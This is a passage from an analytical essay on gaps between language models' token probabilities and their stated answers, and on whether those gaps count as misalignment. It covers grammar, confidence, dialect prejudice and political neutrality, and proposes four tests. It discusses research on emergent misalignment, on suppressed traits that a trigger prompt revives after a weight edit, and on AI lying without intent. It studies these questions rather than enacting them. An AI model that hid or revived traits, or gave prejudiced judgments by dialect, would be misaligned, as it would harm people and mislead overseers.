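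Other recent work treats such scores as a supplement to written answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a similar measure, averaged per token, but warns that it doesn't directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned answers, and tests written answers separately. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers three ways to compare probabilities, but the paper's own results all come from judged text.

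A judge's ratings of a model's answers can also mislead. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that a judge rated 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic or scatological preferences, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. Misaligned answers at such low rates don't show that a model has learned anything malicious.

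Nadaf also tested whether a trait can survive an attempt to remove it. The hidden states differ consistently depending on whether the prompt describes the speaker as reckless or careful. Nadaf edited the model's weights to remove the directions that carry this difference. Pushing the hidden states in those directions raised the margin just as easily after the edit as before, so this test gave no evidence that the trait was gone. A trigger prompt also raised the edited model's margin past the level Nadaf had set as a sign of the trait's return.

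This supports the worry about suppressed traits, but only weakly. The trigger result comes from a single setting. The experiments on edited models measured margins and included no judged answers, so they don't show that a user would have received worse replies. All of Nadaf's experiments use one model of modest size.

### Reasons not to call it misalignment

Many gaps may reflect limited ability. Larger models give more accurate answers when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, as one would expect of a skill, and in Christiano's terms a lack of skill isn't misalignment. A wrong diagnosis would still harm a hospital, but the remedy would be better reasoning. Limited ability is a less convincing explanation for the dialect results, because GPT-3.5 could associate African Americans with favorable adjectives when a prompt named the group, but didn't when the prompt used their dialect.

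No one has shown that models give answers that differ from their scores in order to mislead people. Even the "deception" class in *Cognitive Dissonance* doesn't imply intent. *Truthful AI* offers a definition of lying that doesn't require intent or belief. Under this definition, a false statement is an AI lie if some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little pressure to make it true. Feedback training could be such a process, for example if raters rewarded confident answers whether or not they were right. But researchers would have to show that the rewards led to the false answers, and a gap between the model's scores and answers doesn't show that.

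*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that some of the best-known gaps rest on a category error, because the two probabilities have different targets. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model continuing stories about the coin should write "heads" as often as such stories do, which may be more or less than 60%. A model predicting each toss should always answer "heads", which is right 60% of the time. If it answered "heads" on only a random 60% of the tosses, it would be right just 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model reporting the chance of heads should write "60%".

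Like Rafailov and colleagues, Wagner and Abend think an assistant shouldn't voice an opinion in proportion to its popularity. A model that sampled its answers to "Is Earth flat or round?" from public opinion would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. They prefer a single reply that gives the scientific view and mentions that some people disagree.

Wagner and Abend also object to Hu and Levy's claim that a perfect model would give the same probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet" as after a question about the most likely next word. If "are" has a probability of 0.6 after the phrase, it is the most likely next word and so the correct answer to the question every time. An ideal model would give "are" a probability near 1 when asked. Their argument seems right.

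But the same word is the most likely one whether its probability is 0.6 or 1. Different targets can explain why two probabilities differ in size, but not why a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher score and then picks the ungrammatical one. They don't explain Sam's diagnosis either, because the word "anxiety" was wrong both as a prediction and as a report. And if a model judges defendants or job applicants, its target should be to treat speakers of both dialects fairly, however prejudiced its training text was.

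The argument works best for confidence. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 40% chance of being right, and every other date is less likely. The model should give that date every time, so the date's token probability should be close to 100%, while the model's stated confidence should be 40%. Many studies would describe the 60-point difference as overconfidence in the token probabilities. Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to state probabilities instead. They admit that the stated figures are often badly calibrated, but see this as a weakness of current models that better training could fix.

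Perhaps alignment requires only restraint in behavior, in which case a model that could write something prejudiced but never does is behaving as it should. A filter that blocks fraudulent emails has to recognize the phrases fraudsters use, and nobody would call it misaligned for giving those phrases a high probability in a fraudulent email. People, too, can know a stereotype without acting on it.

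That seems reasonable if the restraint covers everything the model does. But in Hofmann and colleagues' mock trials, the verdicts themselves differed by dialect. A model that rejects racism in conversation but ranks job applicants by their dialect lacks restraint in the decision that matters most to the applicants.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for deciding whether a particular gap deserves the name misalignment in the safety sense:

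- A shared standard: if the model did what people want, would its scores and answers favor the same thing?
- An effect on use: does the gap change what the model does for people, outside the test that revealed it?
- A systematic cause: does the gap persist when researchers change the wording, and can they trace it to training rather than to noise or a faulty measurement?
- A matter of values: would closing the gap require the model to favor different things, and not just to reason or judge more accurately?

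A gap that passes all four is a good candidate, although passing them doesn't prove that the model has a motive. Here is how the main cases do:

| Case | Shared standard | Effect on use | Systematic cause | Matter of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Yes, both should favor the correct sentence in a minimal pair | Small, mostly for people who use a model to check grammar | Partly, since it depends on model size, model family and the form of the question | No, the model misjudges the sentences |
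| Dice and diagnoses | Partly, both should favor the same most likely result, but the probabilities can differ | Yes, if the model commits to a conclusion, as with Sam | Partly, since unrelated earlier results skew the probabilities in many models | No, better reasoning would fix it |
| Confidence | Doubtful, since the probability of writing an answer isn't the chance that it is right | Yes, people may trust an answer too much | Partly, since models overuse high ratings, but the method can decide which measure looks better | Mostly no, unless training rewards a confident tone |
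| Dialect prejudice | Yes, fairness shouldn't depend on whether a prompt names the group | Probably, since it changed mock verdicts, though not in a real court or company | Probably, but the evidence on training is one comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 | Yes, it concerns how the model treats people |
| Political neutrality | No, a model can give balanced answers and still predict partisan text | Unclear, since partisan text mostly appeared after steering or role-play | Yes, tuning makes replies more neutral and adds refusals | Yes, it concerns which views an assistant should voice |

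Political neutrality doesn't work as a shared standard for token probabilities and stated answers, because developers often want the two to differ. When a model refuses to answer an opinion question, its first-token probabilities still yield a choice of letter, but that letter may not reveal an opinion. Wang and colleagues found that when a prompt included a sample answer of "C", their largest Llama 2 chat model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time. They kept shuffling the options, so this was a preference for the letter rather than a political view.

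A wrong diagnosis would become a matter of values if, for instance, the model named a different condition because of the patient's dialect.

Dialect prejudice comes closest to passing all four tests. It fits the outer alignment problem better than it fits Christiano's description of a system that isn't trying to do what people want. Pretraining rewarded likely text, and feedback training probably didn't cover dialect. GPT-3.5 could therefore have done well in both kinds of training and still judged people by how they wrote, without any goal of being prejudiced or hiding it.
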